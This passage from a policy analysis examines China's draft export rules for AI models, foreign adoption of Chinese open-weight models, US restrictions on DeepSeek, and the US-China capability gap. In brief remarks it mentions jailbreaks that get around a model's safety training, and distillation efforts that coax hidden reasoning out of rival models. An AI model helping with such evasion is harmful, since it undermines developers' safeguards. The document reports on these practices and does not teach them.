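The October draft is less strict on chips than the measures the ministry was reportedly asking companies about in July, which would have stopped TSMC and other foreign factories from making Chinese designs. ByteDance could send its design to Samsung with an automatic licence. The limits on how powerful that chip could be would come from the US government.

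The draft also treats open weights more leniently than some of Beijing's advisers wanted. Chen Bing's three-tier scheme from the May roundtable would have required a security assessment before a lab published a frontier model. The draft has similar tiers, with most technology unrestricted, some restricted and some prohibited, but it would automatically license open releases of restricted models. Caixin made the same distinction between past releases, which would be outside the rules, and future ones, which would get the easier treatment.

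The ministry also promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization "more convenience and support" for exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. It did not say what the help would consist of. Exports that already get an automatic licence could hardly be made much easier, so the promise would matter most for a restricted model installed in a foreign ministry's or company's data centre, which otherwise needs an ordinary licence. A member government that wanted its own copy of a closed Chinese model might get it sooner than a European bank.

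The exemptions the spokesperson described for APIs and apps apply to companies using "restricted" models, not prohibited ones. A company that trained a model on core data therefore could not safely offer it to foreigners, even through an API.

It is also unclear whether the automatic licence would cover rented servers, which ByteDance and others have relied on heavily. The licence is for a company's own cloud, or a centre it builds and runs itself. A Chinese lab that wants fast service for customers in Indonesia, for example, may run its model on servers rented from a Malaysian operator. The customers' API access would be unrestricted, but the lab would first have to send the weights to Malaysia.

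The ministry also has not said how small a "lightweight" copy has to be. A compressed model on a phone clearly qualifies and a full-size model on a rack in a customer's office clearly does not, but the status of models on the wide range of workstations and small servers in between is unclear.

### Four models and their routes abroad

The table applies the draft, as written, to four flagship models, assuming that the developer is the exporter and that the catalogue has taken effect. The sizes come from 荣, except for Kimi K3's, which Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported as 2.8 trillion parameters when the model launched in July.

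| Model | Test it meets | App or API | Copy in a customer's data centre abroad | Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters | Free | Free | Free | Already published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Free | Free for the published version | Free for the published version | Already published |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking | Free | Free | Free | Already published |
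| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Free | Ordinary licence | Automatic licence possible | Automatic licence |

Only Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would face a real obstacle, because Baidu has kept its weights private. The other three meet at least one of the tests, but their weights are public, and the exemption for public technology overrides the tests. The exemption would probably not cover unpublished improvements. If Alibaba tuned Qwen3.8-Max further for a bank in Dubai and kept the result private, the new version might well need its own licence.

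Newer models are closer to Baidu's position. Qwen4-Max is closed, so it would need an ordinary licence to run in a customer's data centre abroad if it is over the size limit or ranks in the top ten. MiniMax's M4 is over the size limit and would need the same licence until MiniMax publishes the weights.

The draft would therefore reward openness. A developer that wanted to install a closed model in twenty foreign data centres would have to apply for ordinary licences. If it published the weights first, under one automatic licence, it could install them anywhere without applying again. Publishing would also give the model to its competitors, so few companies would do it only to save paperwork. But a lab that was undecided about publishing would have one more reason to do it, which fits the ministry's stated aim of encouraging open source.

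### Who decides whether a model is in the top ten?

The annex's note defines the top ten by "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export, according to Token Runner. It does not specify which evaluations count or what happens when they disagree, as they often do. Qwen4-Max, for example, narrowly beats Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test but trails it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A company or an official could choose whichever ranking gave the answer they wanted.

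Whether a model needs a licence can also change over time. A model that ranks eighth in March may rank fifteenth in June, and the company could then export it without a licence. That is sensible if the aim is to protect a lead, since old models are worth less. It is awkward for a customer whose two-year contract includes regular updates, because each update could put the model back in the top ten and might need a new licence.

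One advantage of a top-ten ranking over the numerical tests is that it adjusts by itself, because it always covers ten models. Training runs grow every year, so the 10^26 and 2-trillion limits will cover more and more ordinary models unless officials raise them. The ministry has promised to take outdated technologies off the list, but that requires a revision each time.

### Judging one's own exports

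During the registration period, the exporter decides whether its technology is on the list, and may ask the ministry if it is unsure. That makes some sense, because only the lab knows how much computing it used for training, and outsiders cannot count the parameters of a closed model. The agent thresholds are harder to apply, even for the lab. Whether an agent splits up jobs with 80% accuracy depends on the jobs, and 荣's account of the thresholds does not include a test. A company's agent could fall above or below the threshold depending on which jobs the company picked.

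A company unsure whether it must register a model now loses little by doing so, since registration is quick and cannot be refused. MiniMax may have registered some models only to be safe. Once the catalogue takes effect, getting an ordinary licence could delay a contract for weeks or months, so companies would look for reasons why their models are not covered. A company that wrongly decided its model was not covered would break the Foreign Trade Law by exporting restricted technology without a licence. Cautious companies would probably ask the ministry first, and its private answers would then become the rules that companies follow in practice.

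### Could the ministry refuse an automatic licence?

The spokesperson said that automatic licences would "basically" be issued as soon as a company files (基本实现“即报即出”). Chinese trade law has long used such licences for goods that anyone may export, mainly to monitor the trade, and officials must approve any proper application. The draft applies the term to technology that the ministry classes as restricted, for which licensing exists so that the ministry can refuse. The word "basically" also leaves room for exceptions, and the ministry made the easier treatment of copies on a company's own cloud conditional on manageable risk.

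A Chinese lab would test the promise if it wanted to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos. As a large model, the model would qualify for an automatic licence. Officials alarmed by Mythos would not want to grant one, and could say instead that the model generates malicious code and is therefore prohibited. The lab has to classify its own exports and would have good reason to disagree.

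A model trained on important data raises a similar problem. It would be restricted because of what it learned, and publishing its weights would let anyone abroad try to extract that information. Yet the ministry's answers, read literally, would still give its open release an automatic licence. Officials are very unlikely to intend this, so either the final text will add an exception or the licence will not be fully automatic in practice.

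Yuyuan Tantian described the finished system as a way for regulators to identify and cut off transfers that might endanger national security. Regulators could not do that if they had to grant every licence, so the ministry probably means to keep the power to refuse licences and to use it rarely. The two quick registrations reported in October don't show whether this is right, because the ministry had no power to refuse a registration.

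## What would users abroad lose?

Under the October draft, most users abroad would lose nothing they have today. The main exception would be customers who want a private copy of an unpublished model, because the lab would need an ordinary licence to provide it. Users would lose much more if Beijing went further and stopped labs from publishing their best new models. Developers around the world now run a large share of their routine AI work on the labs' published models, because they are cheap and anyone can host them.

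### How much do foreigners use Chinese models?

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open models. On Hugging Face, Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a news item from CCPIT, China's official trade-promotion council. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

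Alibaba also counts more than 3 billion Qwen downloads across all platforms. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, writes that Qwen reached this total in six months, while CCPIT treats it as an all-time total. The all-time reading fits better, because Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads of small Qwen2.5 models in 2025 alone, which already makes 2.8 billion when added to the 2026 figure.

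Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model. An automated system that fetches the same file every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve a million customers. Download counts are also of little use for judging frontier models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

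The best-known figure, that Chinese models took 41% of a year's downloads, probably excludes models of unknown origin. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) also reports that models from individuals and groups with no clear home country make up about half of all downloads. If the 41% were a share of all downloads too, only about 9% would be left for American and all other models.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one account, measures traffic instead. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. The six Chinese models in its top nine took 111 trillion of them, or 53%, and the three American models took 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Two DeepSeek models had 38% of the traffic. A year earlier the platform handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one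 Chinese model was in the top nine.

OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, everyone who uses a chat app, and companies that run models on their own machines. AI agents also raise its token counts because they resend the same files and instructions to the model at every step. By November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of the tokens, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person.

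Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late November, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. Customers evidently still pay high prices for American models when the work is difficult.

The difference in published prices is similar. In August, Fortune (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about one-twelfth the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with comparable benchmark results. The lighter V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5.00 for GPT-5.5. A company whose software reads 10 billion tokens a month would have paid $50,000 for GPT-5.5, $1,400 for V4-Flash and, if the one-twelfth ratio held for input, about $4,200 for V4-Pro. Actual costs may differ because a weaker model may need several attempts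 at a task, and providers give large discounts on text they have already processed. Both companies have released newer models since August.

Executives attribute the switch mostly to cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said its customers' flagship models had become "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. These few comments don't show how many companies have switched, but they are consistent with OpenRouter's data on which jobs are moving.

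### Three users under the draft

A start-up in Jakarta that builds a customer-service program on DeepSeek's API, for example, would lose nothing, because the draft would not restrict API access. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) also finds little sign that ordinary users would lose access. If DeepSeek raised its prices or Beijing later restricted the service, the start-up could buy the same model from another host, because DeepSeek has published the weights. A start-up that built on Qwen4-Max would have no other supplier for that model, because its weights are closed.

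An American cloud company that serves DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 from its own data centre in Virginia, for example, would keep both models indefinitely because the weights are already public. It would also get future open releases, because the Chinese lab would apply for the automatic licence before publishing. The cloud company would have no part in that application and could not appeal if the ministry rejected it.

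The third user is a German bank that wants Qwen4-Max on its own servers so that customer data stays inside the bank. If the model meets one of the draft's tests, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence, and perhaps another for a later update. Until the draft becomes final, Alibaba only has to register the deal.

If the ministry refused, the bank could send its data to Alibaba's API, which its own risk officers might well forbid. Or it could download the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and install it without asking anyone. Many banks would probably do that, so this bank would lose the improvement between two generations of Qwen, plus Alibaba's help with running the newer one.

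### If new top models stayed closed

If the final rules, or private instructions from officials, allowed labs to offer new flagship models only through apps and APIs, the three users would be affected quite differently. Reuters' sources raised a similar possibility in July.

| User | Under the October draft | If labs could not publish new flagships |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up using a Chinese API | Keeps access and can change hosts | Keeps access, with the Chinese lab as its only supplier |
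| US cloud company hosting open weights | Keeps old models and gets new ones | Keeps old models and gets no new ones |
| Bank wanting a private copy | Needs a licence for unpublished models | Needs a licence, and its free alternative gets older |

The cloud company would lose the most. In July, The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If no new weights came out, a host's best Chinese model would be about 19 months behind after a year. A delay would do less damage. If each model had to pass a six-month security review before publication, a version of the delay Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China suggested in July, hosts would stay about 13 months behind, while API customers would stay seven months behind.

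Customers notice such differences quickly when switching is easy. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October, and by 22 November the update was handling 65 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, compared with 15.4 trillion for the original. The most downloaded models, by contrast, are older ones that people still use for simple jobs such as sorting or searching text. Those users would hardly notice a limit on new flagship models.

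Outside developers can also keep a model useful for longer by training it further. Rai reports that they have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open models. Further training can teach an old model a company's documents or a new programming tool, but it can't cheaply add the capabilities a lab gains by pre-training a much larger model.

Most replacements would come from the United States. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, GPT-OSS. At the start of the year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) treated it as proof that American developers could win back some users. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, partly because free models create demand for its chips. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model in July, and Meta released new ones over the summer. In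 Europe the main candidate is Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of its large models.

These companies start from a small base. Seven Chinese developers account for 83% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). All other developers share the remaining 17%, so they would have to serve nearly six times as many tokens to replace the Chinese models completely. Hosts would have the computing power, since they could load an American model onto the servers that now run DeepSeek. Customers would have to retest their software and find a model that was as good for the price. In July Schaefer thought very few American models met the demand for cheap AI that users can control themselves. Several of the models above are newer than her remark, but the OpenRouter figures show no sign that they have changed much yet.

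In the meantime, costs would rise, as The Straits Times expected when the talks became public. A company that now spends $1,000 a month on open-weight tokens would pay $2,800 if it had to move a fifth of that work to closed models at ten times the price. The rise would be steepest for users who have little money and want to run their own systems. Schaefer thinks Chinese models have their most lasting prospects among such users, who include start-ups and public institutions in poorer countries.

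### What the labs would lose

Few Chinese labs publish their foreign revenue. The clearest evidence is in MiniMax's listing documents, which show that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside China, although its total revenue was only $53.4 million. Most of the money came from consumer products such as Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and the video generator Hailuo, neither of which the draft would restrict.

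OpenRouter's figures give a rough ceiling on another source of income for the Chinese labs. The platform handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November at an average of $0.14 per million paid tokens, which comes to $35 million even if customers paid for every token. Open-weight models took a little over a quarter of the spending, and if the Chinese labs had 83% of that, their models brought in less than $8 million for the week. The labs had to share that money with the companies that host their models, and under a licence like DeepSeek's an outside host owes the lab nothing. The estimate excludes DeepSeek's direct API sales, which could be much larger. Yicai Global also concluded that the labs have trouble making money from their lead in traffic.

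Chinese labs have gained users more than income from releasing their models openly. A foreign company that distrusts a Chinese supplier can run the model itself and test it thoroughly before paying anyone. Alibaba earns from this by offering Qwen through its cloud to businesses in South-East Asia and Africa, where some free users become cloud customers.

For this reason critics thought the July proposals would hurt China itself. Schaefer pointed out that earlier Chinese successes abroad, such as TikTok and Temu, had to compete with larger and richer American companies, whereas Chinese labs were almost the only suppliers of cheap AI that users control. A permanent ban on open exports, she said, would amount to "ceding the most momentum China has ever gained due to risk aversion". Trivium China was discussing reports at the time, and the October draft does not include the ban she criticized.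 On the other side of the argument, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The News International that China will have to accept, as Washington already had, that some models will eventually become dangerous.

If open models earn the labs only a few hundred million dollars a year abroad, Beijing could afford to give that up. With a ban, China would mainly lose influence over which models foreign developers learn, adapt and build on, and that would be harder to win back after developers have moved to Nemotron or GPT-OSS.

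### Limits on the other side of the border

Some foreigners may lose access because of their own governments. The strongest American measure in force is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order for federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order does not cover national security systems. It dates from 24 July 2026 but became public only when the Federal Register printed it on 20 October. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the order rests on a 2018 federal supply chain security law and that agencies can ask for exceptions. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also describes the disclosure.

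The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The American cloud company could therefore keep selling DeepSeek-V4-Pro to private customers but not to the Department of Agriculture, and the same would apply to a software maker that built on DeepSeek's weights. Private businesses and individuals can still use the models, according to *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026). The order names DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not cover Qwen, Kimi or GLM. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it would respond to any substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

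Texas, New York and Virginia had already restricted DeepSeek by executive action in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices. These measures apply to public employees and state equipment. Some allied governments took similar steps in early 2025. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers, and Australia removed it from government devices. Italy's data-protection authority went further and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

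The reasons governments give for restricting DeepSeek apply more to its app than to its weights. Virginia's order cited the risk that the Chinese government could get users' data. It also cited studies that found unencrypted transmission and weak resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training (Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*). The first two problems arise only when someone sends data to DeepSeek's servers, but the weights are vulnerable to jailbreaks wherever they run.

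Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app and its model differently. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use the app because of where the data might go and the chance of Chinese propaganda in the answers. By then, Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek-R1 to customers on its own cloud.

Other American limits are still proposals. A Senate bill would have the White House budget office write standards for removing the DeepSeek app from executive agencies (Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*), though the DHS order has already removed it from most of them. In July officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

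A more serious step would be to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, Washington had taken no such action against Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

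Z.ai is already on the list, yet its GLM-5.3-Flash was the third most used model on OpenRouter in late November. This suggests that a listing would not effectively block American access to a lab's technology, although ChinaTechNews says it would. The list restricts exports, and a company that downloads published weights is not exporting anything.

Sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised as a possible response to distillation, would go further because they generally bar Americans from doing business with the company named. If DeepSeek were sanctioned, American developers could no longer pay it for API access. A cloud company that already had the weights might be able to keep serving them, since it pays DeepSeek nothing, but that would depend on how the Treasury wrote the order.

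## How do the two countries' controls affect the AI competition?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably three to eight months behind the best American ones. US chip controls help keep them there, mainly by limiting how much computing Chinese labs can use for training. The controls have also cost Nvidia much of its Chinese business and helped Huawei. Beijing's controls have changed the competition much less, because the October draft would not restrict online access or published weights, through which Chinese models spread abroad.

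### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. By that score, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with fewer tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, released in April, on nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the nine were held out, so developers could not have trained on the questions.

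Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, came closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ten-test index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a score of 46 or 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis presumably revised the index in between. The wider gap may reflect harder tests, newer American models or both.

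| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one American closed model | 93 days |
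| Artificial Analysis, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and leading closed models | 11 to 12 points |

Epoch AI published the second figure in May. The Decoder reports the British figure and adds that the institute had put the lag at six to ten months at the start of 2025. The 93-day figure in EconoTimes comes from a separate index that tracks progress across releases.

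Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts count the gap in months. Scores jump with each release, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. Suppose American models score 50 in January and 56 in June, and a Chinese model scores 53 in September. The gap is eight months counting from the January model and three counting from the June model. Fitting a line through the American scores gives about five and a half months, and scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

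The answer also depends on when someone measures. A lab is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model and falls further behind until the next one. If the frontier moves steadily, then:

average gap = gap at release + half the time between releases

A lab that is three months behind at release and publishes a flagship every six months is six months behind on average. This accounts for much of the difference between the 93 days and Epoch AI's seven months.

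Scores also depend on who runs the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 in Moonshot's own table and 67.2 on Artificial Analysis' page, according to EconoTimes. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, gives 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, so which model ranks higher depends on whose K3.1 Pro score one uses. Rankings based on people's votes can flatter a model by testing only a narrow skill, such as building web pages, the contest Kimi K3 wins in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models, but converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

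The gap is much wider in hacking. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and they call the results preliminary (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

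### Efficient design and shared research

Chinese labs have narrowed the gap partly by getting more out of each chip. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, under 4%, for each token. According to 佘, Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own new designs. One is a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

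Chinese labs also copy each other's published methods, legally and quickly. DeepSeek published the architecture of V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on it about half a year later. American companies can read the same papers, so openness helps keep several Chinese labs near the front at once more than it helps them close the gap with American companies. The leading American labs publish much less about their methods.

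### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a lab sends it many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. A company can legitimately distil its own models, and American labs make their small, cheap models this way. Their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling the labs' models.

A model's step-by-step reasoning is its most useful output for developers trying to copy it, because it shows how the stronger model reached its answer. American labs therefore hide much of this reasoning, and the developers copying their models try to get the models to write it out.

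The public accusations have grown through 2026:

- In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). OpenAI and Google described similar activity around the same time, according to Just Security.
- During the summer Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.
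- In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, and more than 23 million to Moonshot.
- The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

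If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to pre-train a frontier model, but plenty for the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools, the skills that decide most benchmark results.

The counts probably also include some ordinary use. At the peak, the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 per account. One programmer running an AI agent all day can send that many. The American agencies also describe a grey market of proxies that resell access to Claude and similar models in China, and some of their customers may only want a better coding assistant.

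Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from copying. DeepSeek, in documents that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in 2025, said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected probably contained some. 佘 makes a better argument than either denial by pointing out that American labs tightened their defences after K3 came out, and Moonshot still produced a stronger model three months later.

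That would be good evidence if Moonshot had stopped distilling, but it may only have switched to other companies' models. Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun training on the answers of Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to a summary by Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. One person familiar with the company said the new safeguards had slowed its work. Meta publishes the weights of some of its models, so training on their answers may not break any rule.

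The Decoder points out that K3's poor hacking results also fit the accusation. Claude's safeguards block most requests for attack code, so a model that learned from Claude's public answers would learn little about writing it. Moonshot may equally have put no effort into hacking. Distillation probably helps Chinese labs catch up faster, and the slowdown that Reuters' source described suggests it was more than a convenience. It cannot explain the architecture, because nobody can copy that from a model's answers.

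### The case that chip controls work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the US chip controls in a January 2025 essay, after DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people that they had failed. He argued that the best models of 2026 and 2027 would need millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so he had a commercial interest in the controls. Reuters also judged in October, in the report that AsiaOne carried, that the controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese rivals were finding workarounds.

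The argument holds only if Chinese labs are short of chips and not just of money. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors that China had 5% of America's computing power. Money does not seem to be the obstacle for the better-known labs. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. American companies, however, raise far more, so they would have more chips even without any controls. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion.

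The shortage also appears to delay new models. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap and was aiming for the end of the year. Reuters' sources said the new US rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot relies more heavily on rented computing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3. If Moonshot lost all access to them, the time between its flagships could stretch from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

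By the formula above, that would raise Moonshot's average gap from six months to nine, if it were still three months behind at each release. The gap for China's best model would grow by less, because other labs would release models in between. The estimates are forecasts from unnamed insiders, one of whom partly blamed the safeguards against distillation for Z.ai's delay. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Still, two labs with different suppliers are running late at once, and DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascend chips in 2025 also delayed a model.

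Supporters of the controls also expect a shortage of chips to make Chinese AI more expensive to use, but the evidence for this is weak. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, and the newer K3.1 Pro costs $10. DeepSeek's prices remain very low. CAISI found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost, on five of seven benchmarks. Speed is a better sign of a chip shortage. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured the model at 77 tokens a second, slightly slower than average, and Moonshot sells a version two to three times as fast for twice the price.

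### The case that they backfire

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which stands to gain a great deal from looser controls, has argued for years that American export controls give Huawei a protected market and deprive American companies of the income that pays for research. While he was the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks similarly argued that if America would not sell abroad, Huawei would, and other countries would build on Chinese technology.

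Sales figures support the first half of Huang's argument. He says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% for the first half of 2026, and Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year. The usual reply is that Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and then the H200 just after Washington had allowed them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says people in China have hoped for 15 years to build an alternative to the American technology stack.

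Huang's side can answer that, whatever Beijing wanted, Chinese companies preferred Nvidia as long as they could rely on it. They learned that they could not when Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Buyers who went through that will give up something to avoid depending on an American supplier, even if a later administration lifts every restriction. The controls probably sped up a shift to domestic chips that Beijing wanted but could not have forced on its companies so quickly.

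The income Nvidia loses in China is easy to exaggerate. Almost all of a $50 billion market would bring it far more each year than its single quarter of H200 sales did. However, Nvidia has been selling chips about as fast as its suppliers can make them. BIS requires sellers to certify that an H200 shipment to China will not delay American customers, which would be pointless if chips were plentiful. While supply is short, Nvidia loses little because the chips it does not sell in China go to American customers. It would lose much more if demand slumped.

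Some also argue that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. A shortage of memory led DeepSeek to compress its context cache and MiniMax to use solid-state drives. But most of these methods are public, so American labs can use them on far larger clusters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

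The American controls slow Chinese labs now, while a stronger Huawei would hurt America later. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory, which suggests that this harm is several years away. The controls therefore make sense if the next two or three years will decide the competition. A competition lasting decades would be a reason to side with Huang, but not a conclusive one, because Beijing would go on supporting Huawei with or without the controls.

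### If Chinese chips can run models but not train them

Chinese chips already do well at inference but are rarely used for frontier pre-training. If that lasts, US controls will still affect how good Chinese models are, but they will do little to limit how many people use them.

Moving inference to domestic chips would also free a lab's foreign chips for training. Suppose a lab spends 60% of its Nvidia computing on serving customers and 40% on training. If it moves all its customers to Ascend chips, it has two and a half times as much Nvidia computing for training without buying another Nvidia chip. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing behind frontier training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year. At that pace, this one-time gain would cover seven or eight months of growth, or more if growth has slowed.

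Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts a problem many times and the lab rewards the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, and for long tasks it can take most of the computing. A lab could generate them on Ascend chips and update the weights on Nvidia's. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses only Chinese chips, which will test how much of the training work these chips can handle.

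Washington would lose some bargaining power once Huawei's 950DT can match chips like the H20 at inference. Such chips were worth offering while Chinese buyers had nothing comparable, but Beijing could then refuse them without losing much. It would still want only chips suited to training, which Washington least wants to sell.

### Serving agents, and exporting chips with models

AI agents make low prices more important because they use far more tokens per job. When Artificial Analysis measured the cost of its test tasks in July, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 a task, K3 $0.94, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 $0.32 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.04. A company running 10,000 of these tasks a month would have paid $18,000 for Opus 4.8 and $400 for V4-Pro. It would have to check the cheaper model's work more carefully, and if that took an employee more than a few days a month, most of the saving would be gone. Customers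 with simple, repetitive jobs benefit most, which fits the split between open and closed models on OpenRouter.

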